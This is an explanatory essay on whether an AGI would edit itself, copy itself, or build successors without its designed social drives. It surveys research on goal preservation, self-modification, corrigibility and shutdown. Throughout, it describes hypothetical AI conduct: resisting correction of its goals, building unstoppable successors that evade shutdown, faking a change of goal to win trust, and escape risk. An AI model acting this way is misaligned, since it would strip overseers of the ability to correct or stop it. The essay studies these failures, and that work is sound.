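# Building modified copies or successors instead of editing oneself

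## Three ways a software mind can change what it cares about

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual work a person can do, including running long projects without supervision. It would exist as files containing program code and an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. An AGI with access to its own files might be able to change what it cares about by editing them, which people cannot do with their brains. It could also copy the files and edit the copy, or write a different program and train that.

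These options matter for one family of AGI safety proposals, in which researchers hope to give an AGI something like human kindness and conscience and then rely on those traits as it grows more capable. This approach fails if the AGI later removes the traits, or if it leaves itself unchanged and builds a more capable mind that lacks them.

### How a brain-like AGI comes to want things

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on brain algorithms and AGI safety, offers one detailed version of the hope. He studies "brain-like AGI", a system that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. The third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. What he calls the learning subsystem makes up more than nine tenths of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum. It produces useless output at the start of life and becomes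 useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is hardwired by the genome. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem because one of its main jobs is to send the learning subsystem a reward signal that marks what has just happened as good or bad. In his simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn and a human's rewards high social status, so broadly similar learning algorithms lead the two animals to act very differently.

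In a brain-like AGI, the counterpart to the steering subsystem would be the reward function, which is source code that the programmers can write however they like. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes uses the technical name for this arrangement, actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns a model of the world that predicts consequences, and a "critic" learns from past rewards to estimate how well a situation is likely to turn out. To plan, the system imagines a course of action, uses the model to predict the result, and acts if the critic's estimate is favourable.

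The system's learned values therefore determine what it wants at any moment, and the reward function is only the source of those values. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. The hardwired part of the brain has no concept of debt, so this desire must have developed through a long interplay between simple rewards and learned ideas.

This separation complicates any attempt to change such a mind. The reward function is a distinct piece of code that an AGI could find and rewrite, but it doesn't contain the AGI's current desires. Those learned values are spread through a huge web of unlabelled concepts, and in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) Byrnes doubts that careful inspection could keep up with millions of entries that keep changing while the system runs. A new reward function would have to work through further learning, as new rewards gradually weakened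 the desires that the old ones had formed. Byrnes expects it to eventually have this effect, because he thinks an AGI that has spent a long time in the real world will reflect its reward function and that world, and hardly at all its upbringing.

Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject his view that the cortex learns from scratch. Even if they are right about brains, engineers could still build a machine with a separate reward function, and the question of what that machine would do to itself would remain.

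Social drives are built-in rewards that concern other people. Byrnes wants to give an AGI versions of two of them, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's happiness. Approval Reward is pleasure at being thought well of, and he thinks pride in one's own conduct grows out of it. He does not think a mind could reason its way to such concerns without any reward behind them. If programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would produce random moves forever and would never start to pursue justice.

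Byrnes also doesn't think intelligence requires social drives. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but are still competent. He does think an untrained AGI would need built-in curiosity, or it would never learn much. A mature AGI could probably do without that drive, because it would have learned that new information helps with almost any goal. It might also learn that kindness is useful, but this wouldn't replace sympathy, because the AGI would then be kind only when kindness was useful.

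### A research AGI with two costly traits

Suppose a laboratory has a brain-like AGI working on a malaria vaccine. Its designers gave it social drives, and it has grown up with sympathy for people and pride in its own honesty. It partly resembles the AGI that Byrnes currently favours, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that wants to work out what is true and tell people, whether or not they want to hear it. Byrnes expects even that plan to fail.

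Both traits slow the work. When volunteers in a trial report bad reactions, the AGI pauses for longer than the protocol requires. It publishes doubtful results that a less scrupulous researcher would withhold, which makes funders hesitate. After some months it notices the pattern and estimates that a mind with the same knowledge but neither trait would have a vaccine years sooner.

Call this AGI the original. It could act on its estimate by any of three routes.

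The most direct way is editing in place, where the original changes its own running code or learned parameters. There is still only one mind afterwards, and it keeps its memories and skills except for any the edit damages. The original can save a backup beforehand, which makes the change technically reversible, but the edited mind would decide whether to restore it. If the edit removed its sympathy, it would have to decide whether sympathy was worth keeping without feeling any. A botched edit is worse, because it may leave the mind unable to notice the fault, though the laboratory could step in if it knew.

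To make a modified copy, a software mind duplicates itself, including everything it has learned, and changes only the duplicate. The original, which still has sympathy, can then watch the copy that lacks it, compare their work on the same problem, and delete the copy if it dislikes what it sees. With enough computing power, it could repeat the comparison many times. A short test could mislead, however, because the copy inherits the original's learned values as well as its knowledge, so even with an altered reward function it may behave kindly for some time out of habit. The original can also delete the copy only while the copy stays within its reach. If the copy has sent itself to another computer or persuaded the laboratory of something false, deleting it will not reverse those effects.

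The third route is to design a new agent, which the original writes and trains from scratch. It inherits nothing unless the original puts it there. The original can hand over its notes and data, but the new agent must learn to use them, and the original cannot use its own behaviour to predict the new agent's. As with a copy, two minds exist afterwards and the original can stop the experiment early on. The biggest difference is that leaving out social drives such as sympathy takes no work. An original that edits itself or a copy has to remove them, but a new design starts with an empty reward function and lacks them unless the original adds them. Byrnes expects future AGIs to lack human social instincts by default, and to have them only if someone works out how the instincts function and then persuades developers to include them.

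A mind that makes a modified copy of itself, approves of it, hands over the project and then deletes itself leaves one altered mind behind, just as if it had edited itself. But copying gives the unaltered mind a period in which it can still stop the change.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

There is a long-standing argument that the original would refuse all of this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". He uses the word differently from Byrnes, to mean tendencies that will appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to program them in, because they follow from having a goal and being able to plan for it.

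One such tendency is goal preservation. An agent deciding whether to change its goals must judge the change by its current ones. It predicts that it would then pursue the new goals and, in most cases, do less for the old ones, so it declines. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess, which resists being made to play checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

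An improvement to an agent's algorithms benefits it for the whole of its future, and a mistake that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his original paper, Omohundro therefore expects self-modifying agents to study themselves in detail before they change anything, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions keep pursuing them.

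In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the other standard version of the argument. He argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from being changed. He restricts this to final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. The research AGI can abandon one vaccine candidate for another without changing its final goals.

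Bostrom notes that humans usually value survival for its own sake, but software that can move between machines and make exact copies of itself need not care much whether one particular program keeps running. For such agents, he suggests, keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival. On this view, a copy with all the original's memories but none of its sympathy may continue it less well than a new agent that cares about the same people.

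The argument therefore applies to successors as well as to self-editing. A successor with other goals will pursue those goals, so the original has the same reason to object to building one as to changing itself. But changing itself does more harm to its goals. If a chess robot turns itself into a checkers player, no agent is left to pursue chess. If it builds a separate checkers player, it can still pursue chess itself, and it might even benefit if the new robot won prize money that paid for more chess. So an agent that would never give up its own goals could have a use for a successor that does not share them, as long as it expected to keep the successor under control.

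Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow exceptions. An agent might discard part of its goals to save storage if it never expects to need that part. It might also take on a new goal so that others will believe it. In an example Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent acquires a taste for retribution, and shows others that it has done so, to deter attack. A defeated military system may likewise accept changes that keep some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. The exception closest to the research AGI is Bostrom's case of an agent with final goals about its own goals, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. If the AGI values being sympathetic, it has a second reason to keep its sympathy, besides the good that sympathy does for patients. If it instead values being a single-minded scientist, it has a reason to give up its sympathy.

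The argument fits a brain-like AGI less well than a chess robot. It is strongest for an agent with one clear goal about how the world should turn out, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might, like a human, combine such goals with others. Sympathy looks like a goal about the world, because it is a wish for people to fare well. Pride in honesty concerns the AGI's own conduct, so it is less clear that building a dishonest assistant would conflict with it. People also often knowingly let their values change. Bostrom gives the example of someone who cares little for children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to care more.

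### Wanting such a mind, and getting one

Whether social drives would last in an AGI that can copy itself depends on whether the original would want a mind without these drives to exist and, if so, whether copying would make it easier or safer to create one.

Goal preservation suggests that the answer to the first question is no, but the research AGI's sympathy gives it reasons on both sides. People are dying of malaria, and a colder mind might save them sooner. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that an AI that can alter itself will repair whatever it now regards as a flaw, and that even one that began with something like human curiosity might, on reflection, replace the feeling with a calculation of what new information is worth. This is a conjecture about minds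 that do not exist, and curiosity is the favourable case for it, since the calculation would serve much of the same purpose. An AGI that replaced its sympathy with a calculation would need some other reason to include people's welfare in it.

In his talk, Omohundro noted that designers might try to stop an AI from modifying itself by giving it a kind of revulsion at the act. He predicted that a capable system would treat the revulsion as another obstacle, and might build "proxy agents" to do the computations it could not bring itself to do. If he is right, a safeguard that covers only changes to the self would still let the system build a modified copy or a new design.

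Whether a method is "safer" also depends on whom it is safer for. The original considers a method safe if it does not wreck its own mind or produce a successor that works against it, but for the people around it, the danger is that the method succeeds. An original that feared making an irreversible mistake would leave its own sympathy intact, and being able to experiment on a copy removes much of the reason for that caution.

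## Formal agents that weigh a change of goal or a successor with another goal

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that an agent will protect its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument for an agent that can rewrite itself at will. They found that the argument holds for agents that evaluate the future in one particular way, but fails for two other designs that programmers could easily produce if they forgot about self-modification.

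### Three ways of valuing the future

At each time step in their model, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is what it observes. The record of actions and percepts so far is the history, h. A utility function, u, gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent aims for a high total over time. Later scores count for less because each one is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. An agent that scored 1 at every step forever would have a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

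Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting each action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent can stay as it is by selecting its current one again. The model allows any change at any moment. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a proof of good behaviour under this assumption also covers agents with less power to modify themselves.

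An agent that weighs a change of goal needs to predict how it will behave afterward, and it needs a utility function to score the results. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that submits its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent now averages 0.6 points per step. After the edit, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1 points per step under its original utility function.

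The table shows how the three agents in the paper would compare the options. Here u_now is the utility function the agent has when it decides, uₖ is the one it will have k steps later, and hₖ is the history up to that point.

| Agent | Expected total that it maximises | Policy it expects to choose its later actions | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it makes the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
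| Hedonistic | sum of γᵏ · uₖ(hₖ) | The present one (the result is the same with the new one) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | sum of γᵏ · u_now(hₖ) | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | sum of γᵏ · u_now(hₖ) | The one that the edit installs | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It makes the edit because no other choice could give it a higher total. Afterwards it has no interest in chess and may care only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce agents of this type.

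The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but does not foresee that editing itself will change its behaviour. It expects to play chess the same way whether or not it makes the edit, so it is indifferent and might make the edit by accident. It could damage its own circuitry for the same reason.

Only the realistic agent refuses. It also uses its present goal, but it correctly predicts that its edited self would lose games.

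### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem is about the realistic agent. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, then at every later step its next action will be exactly as good by that function as the action the first policy would have picked. This holds whatever policy the agent has switched to by then.

The proof works forward one step at a time. The agent's beliefs give every percept some probability, so if a candidate policy would act worse than the original after any percept, that loss lowers the expected total from switching. An optimal agent therefore doesn't switch. It can still make harmless edits, such as a rewrite that runs faster and behaves identically. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies.

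The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each edit would do. It also assumes "modification independence", meaning that the agent's utility and percepts depend on what it does in the world and never directly on its edits. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent can still be unsafe. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may edit itself to stop learning, because its present values give it no reason to want different ones. An AGI of this type with social drives might keep its sympathy, but it might equally keep a crude early version that its designers had hoped it would outgrow.

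The assumption of perfect choice matters a great deal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best available total by a small amount, ε. The shortfall stays small if the agents can't modify themselves, but if they can, the worst-case loss at step t is ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

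The growth comes from discounting, which gives harm in the distant future very little weight in the present. A slightly careless agent can therefore accept an edit that will ruin its later behaviour. If γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and an ε of 0.01 could let the agent lose all of it after about 920 steps.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but are slightly wrong about their goal or the world. Those agents reject any edit that looks bad by their nearly correct standards. All these results describe worst cases in a model where nobody outside can correct the agent. Even so, they show that being almost rational is not enough for the theorem to apply to real systems, which will all make some bad choices.

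### Adding successors to the model

Everitt and colleagues consider a single agent that rewrites itself. They do not model copies or successors, so the extension that follows is an inference from their definitions, not a result they proved.

In their model, building another agent would belong to the part of an action that affects the world, as moving a chess piece does. The theorem restricts only the other part, in which the agent chooses its own next policy or utility function. A realistic agent would therefore be willing to build a successor with any goal if it expected the outcome to score well by its own present goal.

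The agent applies the same test to a successor as to itself. If a successor with the edited utility function took over all the chess agent's games, the original would expect a total of 1, the same as from editing itself, so it would refuse both. A successor that worked beside it could pass the test, because the original would still get its 6 as long as the successor did not harm its games.

An agent can also value editing itself and building a successor differently, depending on what its utility function measures. An edited agent's later actions still enter the history as its own, while a successor's actions enter only through the original's percepts, as events in the outside world. A utility function that scores events, such as how many patients recover, treats both in the same way, but one that scores only the agent's own actions counts the edited agent's actions and not the successor's.

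The research AGI judges events by sympathy and its own reports by pride in honesty. By its present values, it would object to editing itself to hide doubtful results, because the false reports would be its own. It would object to building an assistant that hid them only if it had some further value, such as a wish that nobody mislead the funders, or a view that building a dishonest assistant is itself dishonest.

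For the ignorant agent, editing a copy is safer than editing itself. It cannot foresee what an edit would do to its own behaviour, but it can make ordinary predictions about other things in the world, including a copy. It could edit the copy, see it start to lose at chess, and conclude that the edit was bad. An agent of this design cannot realise that the same edit would affect itself in the same way, but it would at least have made its mistake on a copy.

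A slightly careless realistic agent could also benefit from building a modified copy instead of editing itself. The agent will take a harm seriously once it is close, even if it looked negligible years in advance. If the original stays unchanged, it can keep judging the copy by its old goal at every step and stop the copy when the harm is near. This removes the cause of the exponential loss that Tětek and colleagues describe, but only while the original can still stop the copy.

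The hedonistic agent gets no direct benefit from a copy that scores higher, unless it counts the copy as itself. If it gives the copy a utility function that always returns 1, the copy scores 1 at every step, but the original's score does not change. The original might use the copy to check that the edit works, but it must then edit itself to get the higher score.

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models reward-seeking agents that each occupy a "slot", roughly a robot body. The environment can copy agents between slots or delete them. A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies, while a slot-centred agent cares only about whichever agent occupies its own slot.

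Orseau offered both agents a reward for moving to another body. When the move cut the program from one body and pasted it into the other, the copy-centred agent accepted whenever this reward was larger than the one for staying. The slot-centred agent always refused.

The outcome changed when the original stayed behind for a step, received nothing, and was then deleted. The copy-centred agent now moved only if the reward for moving was more than (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times the reward for staying, or 11 times if γ is 0.9, because half of its concern went to the original. An AGI that viewed its copies this way would gain from improving them, but it would also count every deleted test copy as a loss to itself, which would discourage experiments on copies.

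### Changing a goal where others can see it

The realistic agent keeps its goal partly because, by assumption, the world does not react to its edits. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) considered cases where other agents can see an AGI's change of goal and treat it differently because of it. They argue that an AGI should change its goal if it expects the change to better serve its old goal. They think this will usually require that the AGI cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function.

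Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI can sometimes serve its current goal best by changing that goal. New behaviour alone would not be enough in these situations, because the change of goal is itself what helps. In their extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything you value unless your values change. Pretending would not help, because the scanner would reveal it.

In a more ordinary case, an AGI promises a person called Alice a reward for cooperating. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward would lower its utility by 3. Once Alice has cooperated, the AGI would only lose by rewarding her, so it won't. Alice foresees this and refuses, which leaves the AGI with nothing. If the AGI first gives itself a strong and visible dislike of breaking its word, Alice can trust the promise. She cooperates, the AGI rewards her, and it ends up with 7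 by its old utility function.

A reputation for honesty could partly serve the same purpose. Miller and colleagues expect it to help an AGI less if the AGI can edit itself, because it could break its word and then regain trust with another edit. They also think that once everyone knows an AGI could make itself honest, others would see its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

Miller and colleagues discuss only an AGI that changes itself, but their example suggests that building a successor might also work. The AGI could leave its own goal alone, build a separate agent that values keeping promises, and give that agent control of the reward. Alice might even find a new design easier to inspect than a large system that had edited itself. But she must also believe that the original cannot overrule its successor. If the original can delete the successor at any time, it could do so just before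 the payment is due.

The feature that makes copying safer for the original therefore makes it less useful for winning trust. To convince Alice, the original must give up control, at least over the reward. This could still be a smaller sacrifice than changing its goal, since it could pursue that goal in everything else. Giving up control of the reward wouldn't be enough if people feared the original itself. In a story that opens the paper, programmers fear that their paperclip-making AGI will turn them into paperclips, so it reassures them by changing its utility function to include their wishes. A friendly successor would not have reassured them while the original was still running with its old goal.

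In the story, the AGI later extends its concern to all of humanity, because it might otherwise have to fear that people it did not care about would turn it off. When it becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. Competitive pressure could give an AGI something like a social drive, and goal preservation could then maintain that drive after the pressure had gone. The story assumes that the AGI really changes its goal, but Miller and colleagues point out that it would serve its old goal better by convincing others of a change without making one, if it could. Others therefore have reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

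The same pressure could also favour colder traits. In one of the paper's examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or both get nothing, and an agent will probably get $80 if the other can see that it would hate to receive less. In an environment of many equally advanced AGIs, where a slight disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues think the survivors might give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whatever influences their rivals. This outcome depends on the AGIs failing to agree to limit the competition.

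A sequence of reasonable goal changes can also end very badly by the standard of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and, so that they can trust each other, both adopt the goal of valuing paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third AGI, which wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now works to reduce the number of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it held at the time.

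To prevent this, an AGI could include in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. A chain of successors carries the same risk if each chooses the next by its own goal. The first agent would have to give its successor a lasting concern for the original goal and hope that the successor passed it on.

### Accepting shutdown and passing it on

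People who may need to correct an AGI want it to accept being switched off, and they want the same of anything it builds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The definition also requires any new agents it creates to be corrigible.

They test the idea in a toy model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, which may include building other machines. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone. Finally, the agent takes a second action. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's ordinary task, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They need to combine these into a single function that meets five requirements:

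1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to apply U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this fails if the two are badly matched. The agent will accept some loss to prevent people from pressing the button if shutdown scores too low, or to get them to press it if shutdown scores too high.

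A technique called utility indifference tries to balance the two. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the subject, gives the aim as an AI that wants to keep its off-switch working even when it is able to modify itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, based on work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, the combined function is:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
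- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

Here a is the agent's first action, and f(a) is a correction equal to the U_N the agent expects without a press minus the U_S it expects with one. The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. After a press, f(a) is already fixed, and the agent gets the most utility by shutting down, which meets the first requirement.

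The fourth is not. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when the programmers press the button, or software that ignores the button. Suppose the second option is slightly quicker to write. With illustrative numbers, the agent's sums look like this:

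| | Machinery that obeys the button | Machinery that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 50 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 − 50 = 49 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| U if somebody presses | 50 + 49 = 99 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The agent chooses the machinery that ignores the button. The result is disastrous under U_S, but the correction grows by just enough to offset the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however large the penalty in U_S and however small the gain in U_N. The agent would still shut itself down on command, but the machines would carry on working. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code, because it will not accept even the smallest loss to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the new version.

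This failure differs from that of the dishonest assistant, where the original's pride did not depend on what the assistant did. In the toy model, U_S does give the unstoppable machinery a very low value, but the mechanism that makes the agent indifferent to the button also makes it indifferent to what would happen after a press.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between the last two requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary U_N maximiser until someone presses the button cannot use any resources beforehand to make its machines stoppable. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent takes bad gambles.

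They are also sceptical of adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. The agent would still have the unwanted incentive, so it would have reason to look for cases the penalty did not cover. If it were instead required to put passing on shutdown behaviour above everything else, it might spend enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

More generally, a restraint on an agent's own conduct may not extend to its successors. An agent can obey a rule perfectly and still have no reason to give up anything to make its successor obey it. Designers who want the rule to carry over have to make the agent value its successor's obedience more than whatever it would gain from a successor without the rule.

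Not all definitions of the problem include the creation of new agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves it out when restating the 2015 definition as three conditions, which cover tolerating correction, not deceiving the programmers and repairing safety measures. It also gives two conditions from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. An agent could meet the wording of both conditions while building a successor that had no button.

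*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The simplest version of the model leaves out successors. A longer version includes an action that launches a new agent, and defines that action so that the new agent inherits all five utilities. The proof therefore assumes that inheritance works. This assumption is natural for an exact duplicate, but a new design that had to learn the five utilities through its own training might learn them badly.

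*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses incentives to remove an agent's reason to resist changes to its goal. The agent can refuse a change without penalty. If it accepts, it receives the reward it would get for refusing, plus a small bonus. To cover successors, Hudson extends the option to refuse to changes in any agents that the first one creates. He also adds a penalty for creating agents that would have a reason to resist changes, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them.

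The extension assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work, but suggests that designers could for now approximate the list with actions that train a neural network on a goal without the property. In tests with language models, instructions based on the basic method cut the rate at which models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%. Hudson's experiments did not involve agents that build other agents, so only the mathematics supports the extension.

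It may also be hard to tell whether a finished successor has the required property. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if a chosen computer program eventually stops. A procedure that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could also predict whether any program will stop, which is known to be impossible.

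Someone could still prove that a particular agent is safe, and Nayebi shows that checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. An agent that watches its altered copy for a month is making this kind of limited check, which proves nothing about the copy's later behaviour.

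## A brain-like AGI with sympathy and pride considers a successor without them

Each agent in those proofs had an explicit utility function, so it was possible to work out which successors it would accept. The research AGI has no such function. Its values grew out of two built-in rewards through long experience, and a plan that looks good by the values from one reward may look bad by the values from the other. Some of its motives also concern the original itself, while others concern the world around it, and this affects how it would judge each of the three routes.

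### The desires that grow from each reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes asks how innate drives in the steering subsystem lead to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness. He proposes a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though he knows of nobody who has identified the groups of cells it would need. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's effects into four types, depending on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about them.

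| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I see them as a friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| I see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the two hostile rewards out of an AGI by permanently fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He isn't sure this would be harmless, because the circuit relies on briefly simulating what another person feels, and a mind that lacked a major human emotion might do this badly.

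All these rewards can come from thought alone. Someone who sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes does not relax, because the brain's reward system reacts to the belief that a spider is nearby as well as to the sight of one. The research AGI could feel distress about patients it has never met, or about people who would be hurt by a plan it was only considering.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that a powerful AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would want only more pleasure and less suffering. He thinks Approval Reward usually keeps humans from such conclusions by making them respect what others want and take pride in following social norms.

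Approval Reward produces two kinds of desire. People want others to admire them in the future, and they also feel pride in what they are doing now. *Social drives 2* (2025) explains pride as a response to an imagined audience. If your friends like baggy jeans, you get a faint reward when you put on a pair and picture their reaction. Byrnes suspects a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

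### How the motives apply to the three routes

The table shows how four motives would affect the research AGI's choice if the resulting mind lacked both sympathy and pride. Byrnes does not compare the routes himself, so the entries are inferences from his account.

| Motive | Editing in place | Modified copy | New design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wish for people to fare well | Usually against | Less strongly against while the original can stop the copy | The same, but the agent is harder to predict |
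| Pride in its own character | Against, if the AGI admires compassion and honesty | Depends on whether it sees building the copy as its own misdeed | The same |
| Relief from guilt | In favour | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fear of damaging itself | Against | No effect | No effect |

An AGI that wants people to fare well would object equally to becoming a callous agent and to building one, but it would also want the vaccine sooner. As an invented example, suppose a callous successor would save a million extra lives if it stayed under control and kill all eight billion people if it escaped. The AGI should then refuse to build it if it thinks the chance of escape is higher than about 1 in 8,000.

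If the AGI edited itself, no sympathetic mind would remain to notice the danger. It might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, an expected loss of eight million lives, and refuse. For a copy that it could watch and switch off, it might estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000. That lowers the expected loss to 80,000 lives, and it would go ahead. An AGI may therefore build a callous successor out of sympathy if it trusts its ability to control one, and other people are harmed if it is overconfident.

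To keep control, the original has to pay attention to what the copy does, and sympathy can make that unpleasant. Byrnes notes that people who find another's suffering painful are motivated to help, but also to avoid noticing it. They can ignore the sufferer, stop seeing them as a person, come to see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. An original that found the trial reports distressing could leave them for the copy to read.

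Social norms could add to the problem. *Social drives 1* discusses a pattern jokingly called "the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", in which people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem and fails to solve it, even if they helped more than those who did nothing. An AGI that had absorbed this norm might expect more blame for watching a callous copy hurt someone than for letting it work unobserved.

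Sympathy for the copy would probably not hold the original back. Byrnes's instinct is to design an AGI's social drives to respond only to people, not even to animals, so the AGI might feel nothing when it deleted a copy that had gone wrong.

Pride is harder to predict, because Approval Reward contains no fixed list of virtues. What the AGI takes pride in depends partly on the people it admires. If they regard building a deceptive agent as a form of deception, it would be ashamed to build one. If they think of AI systems as tools and admire whoever builds the most capable ones, it might be proud of a successor without sympathy or pride. An AGI in a research laboratory could easily come to admire people who build capable AI for a living.

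Byrnes thinks designers could choose whose approval the AGI finds rewarding, for instance with software that recognises particular people. He is less hopeful about controlling which of those people's standards it would adopt. Whenever an admired person praises the AGI, it has made a good impression, but it hasn't always been honest, so he expects it to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

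He prefers what he calls the "desire-first" pathway, in which pride grows out of something the AGI already enjoys. For example, a man who loves wine comes to admire wine experts and then takes pride in being one. An AGI that hated confusion might similarly come to take pride in discovering the truth and sharing it. But this pride would mainly concern what the AGI itself found out and told people. It would clearly object to an assistant that misled it, but might object less to one that misled only the funders.

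When the AGI considers editing itself, pride affects which desires it wants to have. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an agent without Approval Reward wants desires that preserve its existing goals, while humans mostly endorse whichever desires would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. If their friends admire people who change, they are happy to change. Byrnes concludes that Approval Reward creates no particular force for keeping one's desires as they are. He expects that an AGI with Approval Reward could change greatly when it reflected on itself, perhaps more than humans do, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

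Pride could therefore protect the research AGI's sympathy or help to remove it. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire outdoor life, they will probably see walking as what they truly want and reading as an addiction, and the reverse if their friends are bookish. *Social drives 2* argues that this division between true wants and addictions also predicts how people would change themselves with drugs or therapy if they could. An AGI whose colleagues admired compassion would see its pauses in the trial as a sign of good character, but if they admired detachment, it might see them as a weakness and want to edit out the sympathy behind them.

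Guilt gives the AGI a reason to edit itself, but not to build a successor. Suppose it approved a dose that injured a volunteer, and the memory is still painful. Building a copy that feels no guilt would not ease the original's pain. Keeping the mistake secret might not help either. Byrnes thinks people can feel some of the shame of being discovered even when they are certain that nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious.

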